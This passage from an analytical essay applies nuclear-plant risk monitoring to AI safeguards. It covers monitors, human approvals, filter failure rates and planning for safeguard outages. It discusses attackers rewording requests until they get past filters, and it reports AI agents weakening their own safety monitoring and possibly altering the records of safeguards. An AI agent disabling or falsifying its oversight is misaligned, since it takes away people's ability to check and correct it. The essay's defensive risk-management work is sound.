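In the table, green means normal work, yellow requires precautions, and nobody may enter red voluntarily. It works like the decision trees that nuclear planners use for refuelling outages and needs no probabilities.

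On Monday the security team takes the monitor offline for a two-day upgrade. Its rules allow this because engineers are still approving commands. On Tuesday another team has 3,000 routine changes to make, too many to approve by hand, so it switches to automatic approval. Its rules allow this on the assumption that the monitor is running. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but together they let the agent change live systems with nothing to stop it. Nuclear technical specifications have the same flaw of allowing individual decisions without accounting for their combined effect.

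A shared record of working safeguards would have shown the clash before the second team started. The company could then have postponed the changes until Wednesday or given the agent read-only access. Counting commands would also have shown why the timing was so bad, since the agent was about to do perhaps a month's work in an afternoon.

The table can still mislead if the safeguards depend on each other. Suppose the monitor and the engineers' approval screen both get their information from one logging service. If that service fails, the monitor receives no data and the engineers approve commands they can't read in full. The company would count two safeguards when it had one, as Arkansas Nuclear One did when its second diesel relied on power from the first train. Engineers can find such a dependency by drawing a small fault tree for each safeguard and looking for anything that appears in both.

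The company's response to a monitor outage should also depend on the cause. A planned upgrade gives no reason to suspect the approval system. If the monitor stops for an unknown reason, the same software fault or intruder may have affected approvals too, so the company should treat the situation as worse than yellow until someone finds the cause.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Nuclear analysts can list most of the ways a reactor's equipment can fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that nobody can do this for frontier AI, which has general abilities and works in open-ended settings. Wisakanto and colleagues add that a neural network does not divide neatly into parts with their own failure rates, and that an AI system may develop ways of failing that its designers never considered. They compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Nuclear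 models also have gaps, as the corrosion at Davis-Besse showed, but equipment such as a diesel generator does not gain new abilities after a software update, as an AI system can.

The second problem is limited data. A plant can combine its own record of diesel generator starts with decades of industry experience. AI developers have test results, incomplete incident reports and expert opinion. Suppose a filter blocks all of 1,000 harmful requests in a test. Its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, since a filter that bad would have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. That limit applies only to requests like the ones in the test.

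Attackers make this much worse, because they choose their requests. If two filters each missed one harmful request in 100, and the misses were independent, both would miss one in 10,000. But an attacker can reword a request until it gets past both filters, then share wording that may work nearly every time. Attackers can also wait until a safeguard is down. Dismantling diesel A doesn't make the electricity grid more likely to fail, but an attacker who learned of a safeguard outage would have good reason to act that day. A company would therefore have to keep its live risk status fairly secret, which makes outside checking harder. The workshop's participants favoured sharing general findings widely and details only with trusted bodies.

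Nuclear analysts also share a common measure in core damage, a specific event that occurs before anyone outside the plant comes to harm. AI developers have no such measure, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the inconsistent application of their criteria for acceptable risk as an unsolved problem. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that if analysts multiply probability by severity and treat human extinction as infinitely severe, even a negligible chance of it produces an infinite risk. Analysts could not then compare configurations, because every one would look equally bad.

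Counting an earlier event would avoid this, as counting core damage does for reactors. In the illustration, the company could count harmful commands that get past both safeguards and reach a live system. This would not capture every danger, but staff could define the event, look for it and use it to compare configurations. The event would probably have to differ between uses of AI, so regulators could not compare companies as easily as they compare reactors.

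The hardest difference to work around is that an AI system may affect the equipment that monitors it. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had weakened its safety monitoring while carrying out routine tasks (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). A risk monitor relies on people to enter the true state of the plant, and a diesel generator cannot alter what they enter. An AI agent with enough access might alter both a safeguard and the record of whether that safeguard was working. Anthropic expects a related problem once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, and recommends that analysts then consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

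Unlike an ordinary breakdown, an agent's interference with a safeguard is evidence about the agent as well as the safeguard, so it should lower confidence in every other safeguard the agent can reach. Developers could reduce the problem by keeping the record of safeguards on a system that agents cannot change. They could also test the safeguards regularly, as plants do by starting a standby diesel generator once a month. One such test would be to send a harmless command that the monitor should flag.

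### What developers could do with less data

Most of these objections apply to absolute numbers, such as a yearly probability of catastrophe, but much of the daily nuclear practice doesn't depend on such numbers. Jackson and colleagues note that two models may give very different estimates of yearly damage and still rank the same precaution as most helpful. They recommend keeping several models with different assumptions and paying attention to where their results differ.

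Comparisons do not cancel every error, as the invented plant's separate outages showed. A rough assessment could probably show that losing two safeguards is much worse than losing one, but not which of two similar filters matters more.

Qualitative trees need only a list of safeguards, the things each depends on, and rules for how many must work. They miss dangers that nobody thought to enter, as happened at Arkansas Nuclear One. Change triggers need even less, since a company can decide in advance that a new tool or a disabled monitor requires a new review. But someone has to notice the change and tell the people who maintain the assessment, a step that nuclear plants often left informal.

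A rough assessment is also limited in what it can justify. Workshop participants suspected that many current AI risk estimates are effectively lower bounds, because they cover only some of the possible scenarios. Such an estimate can give a company good reason to postpone a change or add a precaution, but it is a poor reason to run longer without a safeguard, since the missing scenarios may be the ones the safeguard was there to stop. American nuclear plants began with the more cautious use. They had been assessing risk before maintenance for years when the NRC first let a plant calculate its own repair deadlines.

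Developers could start collecting better data now by recording, for each safeguard, how often the system needed it, how often it failed, how long it was out of service and what else was out at the time. These records would show how often two safeguards were down together, but they would provide little evidence about catastrophes that have never happened, and attackers would keep changing the failure rates. Jackson and colleagues point out that controlled trials measuring how much an AI model helps novice hackers can already check individual steps in a risk model.
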